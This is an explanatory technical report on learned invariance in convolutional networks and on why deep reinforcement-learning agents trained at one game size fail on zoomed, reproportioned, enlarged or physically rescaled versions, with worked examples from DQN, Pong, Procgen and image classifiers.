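# Learned invariance in deep networks, and why game-playing agents fail when the game is rescaled

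## Invariance, game-playing agents and four ways to rescale a game

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, by trial and error. The network plays a game repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase its score. Programs trained this way have beaten strong human players at board games and arcade games. They also tend to fail when a game changes in ways a person would hardly notice, and one of the simplest such changes is a change of size.

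In a paddle-and-ball game like Pong, a ball bounces between the top and bottom walls of a court, and the player slides a paddle up or down along one edge and loses a point whenever the ball gets past. Suppose an agent has mastered this game on a screen of 80 by 80 pixels, and someone redraws it at 160 by 160. A person could keep playing without difficulty. Whether the agent can depends partly on how its network responds to a transformed image and partly on what "twice the size" means, because the phrase can refer to several quite different changes.

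### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for a function that takes an image as input (a whole network, or one layer of it) and T for a transformation of the image, such as a shift, a mirror flip or an enlargement. The function is *invariant* under T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every image x. A detector that reports only whether there is a ball anywhere on the screen is invariant to shifts, since moving the ball leaves the answer at "yes". The function is *equivariant* if

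f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is a matching transformation of the output. A detector that reports where the ball is behaves like this: move the ball ten pixels to the right and the reported position moves ten pixels to the right.

T and T′ describe the same change but need not be the same operation, because T acts on images and T′ acts on the function's output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, argue that equivariance is generally more useful inside a deep network, because invariant features lose the information about whether they are in the right spatial arrangement. In the paddle game, for example, an agent given only the information that a ball and a paddle are present could not play, because the right move depends on whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

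Networks that play from pixels usually begin with convolutional layers, which have equivariance to shifts built in. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, the feature map, with high values where the picture resembles the filter. For example, suppose a row of pixels is 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0, with a ball two pixels wide, and the filter is (1, 1). The feature map is 0 1 2 1 0 0 0, with its peak at the ball. If the ball moves one pixel to the right, the map becomes 0 0 1 2 1 0 0, which is the same response moved one place to the right. Shifting the image and then convolving it gives the same result as convolving it and then shifting the feature map, apart from effects at the edge of the image.

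In practice, however, many layers move the filter several pixels at a time to save computation. The length of this jump is the stride. With a stride of 2, the first row gives 0 2 0 0 and the shifted row gives 0 1 1 0, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. Only shifts by a multiple of the stride are preserved, as *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows in general. Other transformations are not preserved even with a stride of 1. Cohen and Welling show that rotating the image and then applying a fixed filter gives a different result from applying the filter and then rotating the output. Enlarging the image also changes the pattern of the response. A ball four pixels wide produces 1 2 2 2 1 with the same filter, which has a plateau where the smaller ball produced a peak.

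### What the agent observes, and what counts as a new version

The standard formal model of a game is the Markov decision process, called a decision problem in this report. It has *states* (in Pong, where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving), *actions* (up, down, stay), a *reward* for each step (say +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost) and *transition probabilities*, the chance of each next state given the current state and action. The agent often receives an *observation* instead of the state. In the Pong experiments in *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020), the observation was the last four frames in greyscale, cropped and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total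 reward.

All of this describes one game at one size. Describing several sizes requires the notion of *context*, which means the settings that stay fixed during an episode but differ between versions, such as the height of the court, the speed of the ball or the number of pixels. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the context as a part of the state that no action can alter before the episode ends. Each value of the context defines an ordinary decision problem, so a range of values defines a family of them. The agent may or may not be able to observe which of these problems it faces.

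*Zero-shot generalization* is performance on contexts outside the training set, without further training or any data from those contexts. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games whose levels a program generates from a random seed, the usual protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. Zero-shot generalization demands more than handling unfamiliar states within one game, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the two. Our paddle agent constantly encounters new ball positions and handles them well, but it has encountered only one court size. Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark with purely seed-generated levels in which agents train on a single level and are tested on all the others, and they suspect this is because the task would be too hard.

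A common score for such a test is the generalization gap, the average return on the training versions minus the average return on the test versions. But an agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero, and a rescaled game may be harder for any agent. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how far an agent's return falls short of the best achievable in each context or, if that is unknown, of the return of an agent trained on that context alone. This seems a fairer way to compare results across games of different sizes.

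### Symmetries of a decision problem

The paddle game is, in an obvious sense, still the same game when it is turned upside down, even though the picture and the correct button change. Balls that were heading for the top wall now head for the bottom one, and pressing "down" earns exactly what pressing "up" earned before.

The obvious sense can be made exact. Let L be a mapping of states to states (here, the flip) and K a mapping of actions to actions (swap up and down, leave "stay" alone). Together they form a symmetry of the decision problem if they preserve rewards and transitions:

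R(s, a) = R(L[s], K[a]) and P(s′ | s, a) = P(L[s′] | L[s], K[a])

for all states s and s′ and all actions a. When both conditions hold, a state and its mirror image are worth the same, and the best action in the mirror image is the mirror image of the best action. So the value is invariant and the policy is equivariant. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) derives the link in general: if the values of state-action pairs are invariant under the symmetry and consistent with one another from each step to the next, then the policy that always picks the highest-valued action is equivariant. An *invariant* policy would be a blunder here, as it would press "up" in both pictures and lose the point in one of them.

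A structure-preserving map of this kind is called an MDP homomorphism. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map from the states of one decision problem onto the states of another, together with a map of actions that may depend on the state. Several states may map to the same state, so a homomorphism can merge states as well as permute them; the mirror flip is the special case in which the map is invertible. An optimal policy for the simpler problem remains optimal when carried back to the original. The general definition matters for rescaling because the small and large games are two separate problems, and we need to know whether such a map takes one onto the other.

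Exploiting a symmetry can speed up learning. Van der Pol and colleagues built the mirror rule into a network's weights, and the network learned Pong faster than an ordinary convolutional network over the 15 million frames they measured. On Breakout, another paddle game, the difference was much smaller.

Assuming a symmetry that does not quite hold can hurt performance, though, and Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* that symmetries almost never hold everywhere in real tasks. In their example, an agent is heading for a goal when the scene is rotated by 90 degrees, but one obstacle stays in place and the rotated action runs into it. The paddle game would have the same problem if the paddle could reach the bottom wall but not the top one. Such local errors spread because each state's estimated value depends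 on the estimates for the states that follow it. If the false symmetry causes an error of at most δ in a single step, the error in the optimal values can be as large as δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight on rewards one step later. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times δ. Many tasks will stay well below this upper bound, but it explains how an error in one corner of the court could spoil play elsewhere.

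### Four ways to make the game bigger

Kirk and colleagues sort the differences between versions of a task by whether the starting states, the dynamics, the observations or the reward vary. Size is not one of their categories and would not work well as one, since a change of size can fall under any of the first three.

An *image zoom* draws the same game with more or fewer pixels and keeps all proportions. Only the observation changes. The ball keeps its position relative to the paddle and the walls, and if "up" was the right action before, it still is, so the policy ought to be invariant. The exception is a game in which the action is itself a place on the screen, such as a tap on a touchscreen. If the picture doubles in size, the coordinates of the right tap double too, so the policy ought to be equivariant. Unlike enlarging, shrinking can remove information. If the ball becomes smaller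 than a pixel, it may vanish from the image, and no policy can act on the missing information.

A *proportion change* resizes one object or distance and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the ball will arrive 6 pixels above the centre of the paddle. A paddle 8 pixels long covers 4 pixels on either side of its centre, so it has to move up. A paddle 16 pixels long covers 8 and can stay where it is. No relabelling of the actions turns one game into the other, because the paddle's length determines which balls it returns. The resized game is a different problem, although the old policy may still do well in it. An agent that always centres its paddle on the ball does no worse when the paddle grows, but an agent that used to catch balls with the tip begins to miss when the paddle shrinks.

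In a *grid enlargement*, the board gets more cells while each cell keeps its meaning. This changes the problem even though the rules for each cell stay the same. Suppose the paddle game has a board of 10 rows and 10 columns, a paddle three cells long, and a ball that moves diagonally, one row and one column per step. The ball is in row 8, moving up, five columns from the paddle, whose centre is in row 9. The ball bounces off the wall at row 10 and reaches the paddle's column in row 7, so the paddle must move down. If the board is enlarged to 20 by 20 and the ball and paddle start in the same cells, there is no wall at row 10, so the ball arrives in row 13 and the paddle must move up. Far from the walls, the best action is often the same on both boards, but in this state it is reversed. The larger board also has states with no counterpart on the smaller one, such as a ball fifteen columns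 from the paddle.

*Physical rescaling* changes the lengths, masses or speeds in the game's dynamics. If every length and speed doubles, the ball takes as long to cross the court as before and the paddle takes as long to meet it, so the best direction is unchanged. If the action is a speed rather than a direction, the right speed doubles, which is equivariance again. If only the ball's speed doubles, the paddle has half the time to meet it, so it has to set off earlier and can no longer reach some balls.

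The difference lies in ratios, above all the ratio of the time the ball takes to cross the court to the time the paddle takes to cover its height. Engineers call two systems dynamically similar when all such ratios agree, a term used in *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025). Dimensional analysis is the method for listing the ratios. According to Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, an optimal policy stays optimal in a similar system once its inputs and outputs are converted to the new scale, but this is not guaranteed if the systems are not similar. They include the simulator's time step among the quantities that have to match. If all the lengths double but the speeds and time step stay the same, the ratio between the ball's and paddle's travel times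 does not change, but the agent makes twice as many decisions while the ball crosses.

One kind of rescaling can hide another. A court twice the size, drawn at half the pixels per metre, produces the same still picture as the original. If the speeds have not also doubled, the ball moves across the screen at half its original speed, which can be detected only by comparing several frames.

### Why "ignore size" is the wrong goal

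An agent that ignores size entirely is the right goal for image zoom with directional controls, but not for the other rescalings. Benjamins and colleagues give the general reason. They prove that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the context is among its inputs. The proof uses what they call a conflict state, a state that can occur in two contexts and calls for a different action in each. A policy without access to the context must act the same way in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The ball in row 8 is such a state, because the correct move is down on the small board and up on the large one. An agent that had learned to ignore the height of the court would have to lose one of those points.

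The theorem has limits. If two versions have no conflict state, one policy can serve both without any information about which is which. An agent that observes the whole court also already has the context, because the observation includes the wall's position. Benjamins and colleagues grant this, though they doubt that it is a mechanism to rely on. Access to the context also does not ensure that training will make good use of it. When they gave their agents the context as an extra input, a simulated walker in a fluid of varying thickness learned faster and scored higher, but a pendulum of varying length showed no meaningful difference on average.

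## How a game-playing network is tied to the size of its screen

The standard network for Atari games cannot process a zoomed image, although zooming ought to be the mildest of the four rescalings because it leaves the right action unchanged. Mnih and colleagues published that network in 2015 as part of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. For each joystick action, the network outputs an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

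### One frame, layer by layer

The input is a stack of the last four frames in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels. It passes through three convolutional layers, each followed by a rectifier that replaces negative values with zero. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which reuses the network unchanged, the first layer has 32 filters 8 pixels wide with a stride of 4, the second has 64 filters 4 pixels wide with a stride of 2, and the third has 64 filters 3 pixels wide with a stride of 1.

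A filter of width k that moves s pixels at a time across a row of n pixels fits in

⌊(n − k)/s⌋ + 1

places, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The first layer therefore turns 84 pixels into (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions. The second turns 20 into 9, and the third turns 9 into 7. What comes out is 64 feature maps of 7 by 7, one for each filter in the last layer.

The convolutional layers work on a frame of any size, because the same filters can slide over a larger picture and produce larger maps. The network starts to depend on frame size at the flattening step, which writes all the maps out as a single list of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers. This list goes into a fully connected layer of 512 units. Each unit multiplies every number by a separate weight and adds up the products, so the layer has 3,136 × 512 = 1,605,632 weights. The three convolutional layers together have only 77,824,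 so about 95% of the network's weights are in this fully connected layer.

| Stage | 84 × 84 frame | 168 × 168 frame |
|---|---|---|
| First layer (width 8, stride 4) | 20 × 20 × 32 | 41 × 41 × 32 |
| Second layer (width 4, stride 2) | 9 × 9 × 64 | 19 × 19 × 64 |
| Third layer (width 3, stride 1) | 7 × 7 × 64 | 17 × 17 × 64 |
| Flattened list | 3,136 | 18,496 |
| Weights needed for 512 units | 1,605,632 | 9,469,952 |

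A frame of 168 by 168 pixels produces 18,496 numbers, and the fully connected layer has no weights for 15,360 of them, so the program stops with an error. Keeping only the first 3,136 numbers would not help, because they would no longer correspond to the same positions in the image. If we write out one map row by row, the eighth number starts the second row of a 7-by-7 map but is still in the first row of a 17-by-17 map.

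The network does accept slightly oversized frames. Any frame from 84 to 91 pixels wide gives a 7-by-7 map, because rounding down discards any surplus. The output then depends only on the first 84 rows and columns, so a ball in the surplus columns has no effect on it.

### What resizing the frame repairs

The usual remedy is to resize every frame to 84 by 84 pixels before it enters the network, which DQN needs anyway. The console's picture is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), it is shrunk to reduce the computation needed to process it.

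Suppose the paddle game is displayed at 168 by 168 pixels, with everything drawn twice as large. Resizing halves the court, the ball, the paddle and the distance the ball moves between frames, so the result is close to what the network received in training. This corrects for image zoom, apart from small differences in individual pixels. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so a ball that was two bright pixels wide in training may become one bright pixel with a grey one on either side.

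Resizing the picture preserves a change in proportions. If the paddle grows from a tenth of the court's height to a fifth, it still covers a fifth in the smaller picture.

A larger field is worse, because resizing the frame shrinks objects that were already the right size. If the court doubles in height and width while the ball stays 4 pixels wide, the frame again measures 168 by 168, and shrinking it to 84 by 84 leaves a ball 2 pixels wide and a paddle half its familiar length. Cropping the frame to 84 by 84 would keep the objects at the right size, but it would show only a quarter of the court and often leave out the ball. With a fixed input size, the designer has to give up either the familiar object size or the view of the whole field.

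Changes in speed also reach the network uncorrected. A first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames of the stack. A ball 2 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels per frame sweeps over 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 pixels in four frames, which just fits. At 4 pixels per frame it sweeps over 14, so a filter that has learned to respond to the slow ball's track covers only part of the fast one's. The number of frames the agent skips also affects how fast objects move in the input. In *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), which follows the 2015 set-up, only every fourth console frame enters the stack, so a speed of one pixel per console frame becomes four pixels per frame in the input. Skipping fewer frames would make everything in the game move more slowly in the network's input.

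### Where the dependence on position and size comes from

Even when a frame has the right dimensions, the network may respond differently to the same object at a new position or size. One cause is the fully connected layer, which has separate weights for every position. Suppose a unit in this layer has weights w₁ to w₇ and receives the feature map from the previous section, 0 1 2 1 0 0 0, which peaks at the ball. The unit computes w₂ + 2w₃ + w₄. When the ball moves one pixel to the right, the unit computes w₃ + 2w₄ + w₅. The design doesn't require these two sums to be related. If the ball never reached the right end of the row in training, the weights there were never trained to respond to it.

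*Learning to Play* calls convolutional networks "shift-invariant feature recognizers", a common description that does not fit this network. Its convolutional layers are roughly equivariant to shifts, and the layer after them is neither equivariant nor invariant. This is not in itself a defect for Pong, but the network has to learn the relation between ball and paddle separately for each part of the screen.

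Strides are a second cause. The network's strides of 4, 2 and 1 multiply to 8, so the last map is an exact shifted copy only when the image moves by a multiple of 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically. This is true of one shift in 64. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, calculate one shift in 3,600 for InceptionResNetV2, a deep image classifier with a combined stride of about 60.

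Blurring the signal before skipping pixels would solve the problem in a purely linear system, but Azulay and Weiss show with a small example why it fails in a neural network. The example starts with a single bright pixel, 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, and a copy shifted one place to the left. Blurring turns them into 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 and 1 4 6 4 1 0 0. Keeping every second value gives 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0. Both rows still add up to 8, so a network that used only the total would respond to them identically. But if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, much as a rectifier does after a unit subtracts a constant, the rows become 0 0 0 0 and 0 6 0 0. The totals are now 0 and 6, so a shift of one pixel can determine whether the network detects the object.

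The edges of the image also give the network information about position. A filter placed at the edge would extend past the picture. The network can skip such placements, as the Atari network does, or it can pad the picture with extra values, usually zeros. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) counts how many filter placements cover each pixel. For a filter 3 pixels wide without padding, one placement covers the outermost pixel, two cover the next, and three cover each pixel further in. With one zero added on each side, two placements cover the outermost pixel. The counts become equal only when the padding is wide enough for every weight of the filter to pass over every pixel.

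Unequal counts are enough to reveal where an object is. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5-by-5 filter and zero padding to tell a picture in the top-left corner from the identical picture in the bottom-right corner. The network learned to do this perfectly, even though it kept only the highest value in the filter's output map, which should erase position. A filter can distinguish the corners if its response falls inside the map for one corner and outside it for the other.

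In deep networks the effect reaches far into the image, because each layer passes it on. When Kayhan and van Gemert put black borders around their test images, ResNet-18, a medium-sized classifier, could still tell the two positions apart with a border of 128 pixels. In an ordinary 224-by-224 image, by comparison, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge. Kayhan and van Gemert credit Islam and colleagues with independently discovering that convolutional layers can encode absolute position. This probably matters little in the 2015 Atari network, since its fully connected layer has access to position anyway. But a network that locates the ball by its distance from the edge of the picture will get the ball's position wrong when the field grows and the edge moves away.

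Changes in size are harder to handle than changes in position because convolution has no built-in way to relate a pattern to an enlarged copy of it. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, point out that a convolutional network must learn any invariance to scale from data. For example, the filter (−1, 1, 1, −1) suits a ball two pixels wide with darkness on both sides. On the row 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 it gives −1 0 2 0 −1, which the rectifier turns into 0 0 2 0 0, with a single peak at the ball. On a ball four pixels wide, 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0, the output after the rectifier is 0 0 1 0 1 0 0. The strong response has split into two weaker ones with a gap between them, and a later layer could easily treat them as two small objects. Scale-equivariant layers, which a later section explains, apply related filters at several sizes to avoid this.

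### How large the effects are in image classifiers

The best measurements of invariance come from networks that label photographs. These networks use the same kinds of layers as game-playing networks, and they should clearly be invariant to small shifts, since moving a dog one pixel to the right doesn't change the correct label.

Azulay and Weiss tested six trained classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels and placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels. In one test they then moved the photograph by one pixel, and in another they left it in place and enlarged its shorter side to 101 pixels. People cannot see either change. The most probable label changed for up to about 30% of the photographs, depending on the network and the test.

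The black background is unlike anything in the training data, which could itself cause errors. To check this, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph. Near 220 pixels, about the size the networks expect, a one-pixel shift or enlargement changed the label roughly 10% of the time. Near 100 pixels, the figure was about 30% for the more modern networks. They conclude that the networks learned to be invariant only for images that resemble the training images, in which photographers had mostly placed the object large and in the centre. If they are right, game-playing agents would probably handle rescaling poorly too. An agent trained at one size has seen even less variety than these classifiers, and shrinking a larger field into the old frame shows it objects at an unfamiliar size.

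Azulay and Weiss also found that a small classifier with a stride of 1 throughout was perfectly invariant to shifts, even at image sizes absent from its training, and about as accurate as a version with larger strides. They consider this approach too computationally demanding for large images. It also helps only with shifts, because a filter that fits one object size still fits only that size when the stride is 1.

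Touvron and colleagues changed the resolution of the whole picture. They trained ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, on images of 224 by 224 pixels and tested it at other sizes without retraining. Accuracy was 77.0% at 224 pixels, 65.4% at 128 and 29.4% at 64. Larger images affected accuracy much less. It was highest at 288 pixels, at 78.4%, and was still 76.6% at 448, twice the training size.

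The network does best at a size it was not trained on because the training procedure cuts out random parts of each photograph and enlarges them to fill the frame. Touvron and colleagues calculate that, as a result, objects in the test images appear on average at 0.80 times their size in training. Enlarging the test images by 1/0.80 = 1.25 compensates for this, and 1.25 × 224 is 280, close to the best size they found. Matching the size of the objects in pixels therefore matters more than matching the size of the picture.

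I would not count on the small loss at double resolution carrying over to game-playing agents, because random enlargements in the tested network's training had already magnified objects by up to about 3.6 times.

 An agent that has only ever played at one size has had no such practice.

Resolution also affects the numbers that reach the final layers. At 224 pixels, the last maps of ResNet-50 are 7 by 7, and the network averages each map into one number. At 64 pixels, the maps are only 2 by 2. Touvron and colleagues found that this change raises the share of averages equal to zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. The final layers learned their weights on a different range of inputs. Retraining only the last few layers at the new resolution brings the distribution close to the original, but this is further training, so it does not count as zero-shot generalization.

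Larger models and datasets have reduced the sensitivity to shifts without removing it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on very large image sets that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. For each test image, they found the picture with the most similar representation among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether shifting the test image by one pixel changed the match. At least one such shift changed it for 43% of test images with OpenCLIP and 38% with DINOv2. Predicted labels changed much less often. The worst one-pixel shift changed the label for 15% of images with OpenCLIP and 7% with DINOv2, while a random one changed it for 6% and 2%.

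An agent built on such a model would receive the representation as input, so the higher figures are more relevant, although a different nearest picture need not lead to a different action. Shifman and Weiss also found a partial fix that takes little compute. A fixed rule chooses which part of the picture enters the network, so two shifted copies usually yield the same crop. For DINOv2, this cut the 38% figure to 5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

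### Averaging instead of flattening

ResNet-50 can process pictures of different sizes because it uses global average pooling instead of a flattening step. The pooling replaces each feature map with the average of its values. In the Atari network, this would turn the 64 maps into 64 numbers whether they measure 7 by 7 or 17 by 17. The fully connected layer would then need 64 × 512 = 32,768 weights instead of 1.6 million.

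Researchers in reinforcement learning took up pooling for a different reason, which is that larger networks often play worse than smaller ones. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of this problem to the connection between the last feature maps and the first fully connected layer. "Scale" in their title means the size of the network, not the game. They trained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps, with five runs per experiment, and made the fully connected layer up to eight times wider. Pooling substantially raised the scores of the widened networks. Most of these experiments used Impala, which is deeper than the 2015 network, but pooling also helped the 2015 network, and it helped on the full set of 60 games. Sokar and Castro did not test any agent on a resized game.

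*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) adds pooling to the Impala network and tests it on Procgen levels that the agents did not see in training. For Procgen's 64-by-64 images, the basic Impala network has 626,256 adjustable numbers, 83.76% of them in the layer after flattening. The largest network with pooling scored 17% higher than Impala on unseen levels, with 35% fewer adjustable numbers. Because all Procgen images are the same size, these results don't show whether pooling helps agents handle new screen sizes.

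Part of the gain may come from the network depending less on absolute position. In Bigfish, a game in which the player moves freely around a fixed screen, Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the characters together against the background and measured how much the action probabilities changed. They changed considerably with flattening but much less with pooling. Invariance to this shift is useful because the characters keep their positions relative to one another, so the right action should usually stay the same.

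Pooling averages each feature over the whole map, which discards where the feature occurred. Separate averages for the ball and the paddle would not show which is higher, but pooled agents can still play because a single feature may combine several objects. Each cell in the last map of the 2015 network depends on a square of 36 by 36 pixels, so a filter can learn to respond to a ball just above a paddle, and the average then shows that this arrangement occurs somewhere. The square is too small to contain both the paddle and a ball on the far side of the court. In Impala, with its usual 3-by-3 filters, the region is more than 130 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole Procgen image. Padding can also provide information about absolute position.

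The lost information matters in some games. When the picture stays centred on the player, an object's position on the screen shows how far it is from the player, and the right action depends on that distance. In two of the three such games that Trumpp and colleagues compared closely, Coinrun and Ninja, flattening did better than full pooling, especially early in training, though the advantage faded on the harder levels. Averaging over each quarter of the map separately, which keeps rough information about position, matched flattening in these games and beat it in the others, where full pooling was better still.

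Pooling also leaves a problem specific to larger games. Suppose a ball produces the value 1 in a single cell. In a 7-by-7 map the average is 1/49, or about 0.020. If the field grows until the map measures 17 by 17 and the ball stays the same size, the average drops to 1/289, or about 0.0035, and the later layers receive a signal roughly a sixth as strong as in training. In an image zoom the ball grows along with the field and covers about four cells, so the average falls only to about 0.014. Summing the values instead of averaging them would keep the total at 1 when the field grows but raise it to about 4 under a zoom, so neither method suits both kinds of rescaling. Some board-game programs nevertheless rely on pooling to handle boards of varying size, as a later section describes, but pooling did not help in the simple jumping game of the next section.

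## Why training does not single out the right invariance

A network can be capable of ignoring position and still learn a rule that depends on it. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, showed this with a simple game that can be solved by jumping when the obstacle is a certain distance away. Their agent learned to play six versions perfectly and failed at nearly all the others.

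### A game with one correct jump

The screen is a black square of 60 by 60 pixels with a white floor one pixel thick. The agent controls a grey rectangle, 5 pixels wide and 10 high, which starts at the far left. A white obstacle, 9 pixels wide and 10 high, stands on the floor. The action "right" moves the rectangle one pixel. The action "jump" sends it diagonally up to a height of 15 pixels and then down at the same angle, and actions have no effect while it is in the air. Each pixel of progress earns one point, and the episode ends when the rectangle touches the obstacle or reaches the right-hand side.

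The rectangle is high enough to clear the obstacle only during the middle part of the jump. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose the sizes so that exactly one starting point works, which makes an agent unlikely to succeed by chance. The versions differ in floor height and obstacle position. There are 1,271 of them, which matches 41 floor heights times 31 obstacle positions.

The agent used the 2015 Atari network and trained on six versions. It solved all six, but only 36 of the other 1,265, or 2.8%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues then placed the game screen inside a black frame of 80 by 80 pixels, choosing its position at random in each episode from up to 441 possibilities. Trained this way, the agent solved up to 1,263 of the 1,265 new versions, or 99.8%. An agent trained with the screen at a fixed position in the frame did no better than the original one, so the larger frame did not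 cause the improvement. The pattern was the same for a variant of DQN and for A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each region of a feature map, was one of three other remedies that did not help. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tried it at several depths and without the fully connected layer. It may have failed because the network's combined stride of 8 is coarse for a game that requires a jump at one exact pixel.

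The second was a form of meta-learning, which here means training the network so that a learning step on one version also helps on another. It minimizes

L₁(θ) + L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, L₁ and L₂ are its errors on two versions of the game, and α is the size of the learning step. The second term is the error on version 2 after one step of learning on version 1. The formula itself suggests why this made no difference. If a network has memorized both versions perfectly, L₁ is at its minimum and its gradient ∇L₁ is zero, so the learning step changes nothing and both terms are as low as they can be. The formula may affect the path that training takes, but a memorized solution satisfies it as well as a general one does.

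The third remedy, adversarial training, penalizes the agent if a second network can identify the version being played from a hidden layer's outputs. After this training, those outputs no longer formed a separate cluster for each version. The agent still solved all its training versions but did no better on new ones. This can happen because a layer that contained only "jump now" or "not yet" would reveal almost nothing about the version, even if earlier layers had computed that answer from a list of memorized positions.

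### Two rules that earn the same reward

Suppose an agent should jump when the obstacle is 18 pixels ahead, and three of the training versions have obstacles at columns 25, 35 and 45. The agent could play these versions perfectly by following either of two quite different rules.

| Obstacle at column | Rule A: jump when the distance is 18 | Rule B: look up a memorized column |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (training) | jump at 7 | jump at 7 |
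| 35 (training) | jump at 17 | jump at 17 |
| 45 (training) | jump at 27 | jump at 27 |
| 30 (new) | jump at 12 | no entry |

Both rules earn the full reward in every training episode, so the reward does not favor A, and playing the same versions for longer does not change this. Memorizing also takes little of the network's capacity. A perfect run scores 57 points at one point per pixel, so six perfect runs contain only 342 steps, while the fully connected layer has 524,288 weights for a 60-by-60 screen.

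Better features would not solve the problem either. Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that even an agent given the exact coordinates of the rectangle and the obstacle can follow either rule. The agent needs a particular invariance, in which its decision stays the same when both move together and changes when only one of them moves.

Random placement does not rule out memorization. The obstacle's column in the large frame still determines the column at which to jump, so a lookup table would still work, but it would need many more entries. Random placement also makes many test versions resemble training versions. An obstacle at column 30 looks much like one at column 25 on a screen shifted five pixels to the right. Part of the rise from 2.8% to 99.8% may therefore come from training on more positions, without the network learning to compute distance in general. The agent could also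 clear two obstacles in a row, which it had never met in training. This is better evidence for a general rule, although Tachet des Combes and colleagues give no success rate for it.

### The same ambiguity for size

Tachet des Combes and colleagues did not resize anything in their game. Random placement moves the screen without changing its size, so the right distance for jumping is the same number of pixels in every training picture. If that number is 18, "jump at 18 pixels" and "jump at 3.6 times the rectangle's width" describe the same behaviour, and random placement gives the agent no evidence about which rule to follow.

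If everything doubles, including the distance the rectangle covers in each step, the right distance becomes 36 pixels, which is still 3.6 widths. An agent that still jumps at 18 pixels jumps too late and crashes. Training at both sizes would rule out the fixed distance, but the agent could still learn a new lookup table with two entries, 18 pixels for a narrow rectangle and 36 for a wide one. That table would have no entry for a game at one and a half times the original size.

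Changing the game's proportions leads to a different result. If only the obstacle doubles in size, it is 20 pixels high, and a 15-pixel jump cannot clear it from any position. No policy can win this version, so poor results on it would not be evidence about the agent's invariance. If the agent had another action available, such as a higher jump, it would need to notice the obstacle's height. If the obstacle instead shrinks within its old outline, the old jump still works, and the agent could safely ignore the height.

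### Many solutions with the same score

The general term for this ambiguity is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different models that score about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. In the early stage, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. Growth is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. As with the two rules for jumping, both pairs of numbers fit the early observations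 but lead to different predictions about the later course of the epidemic.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from one in which the training data favour the wrong answer. They cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In the jumping game, by contrast, the distance rule gets a perfect training score, but training still does not produce an agent that follows it.

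D'Amour and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. The networks had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, the closest of these tests to a picture redrawn at low resolution, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the altered images. A larger classifier trained on far more data reached 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its accuracy still varied several times as much on them as on ordinary images.

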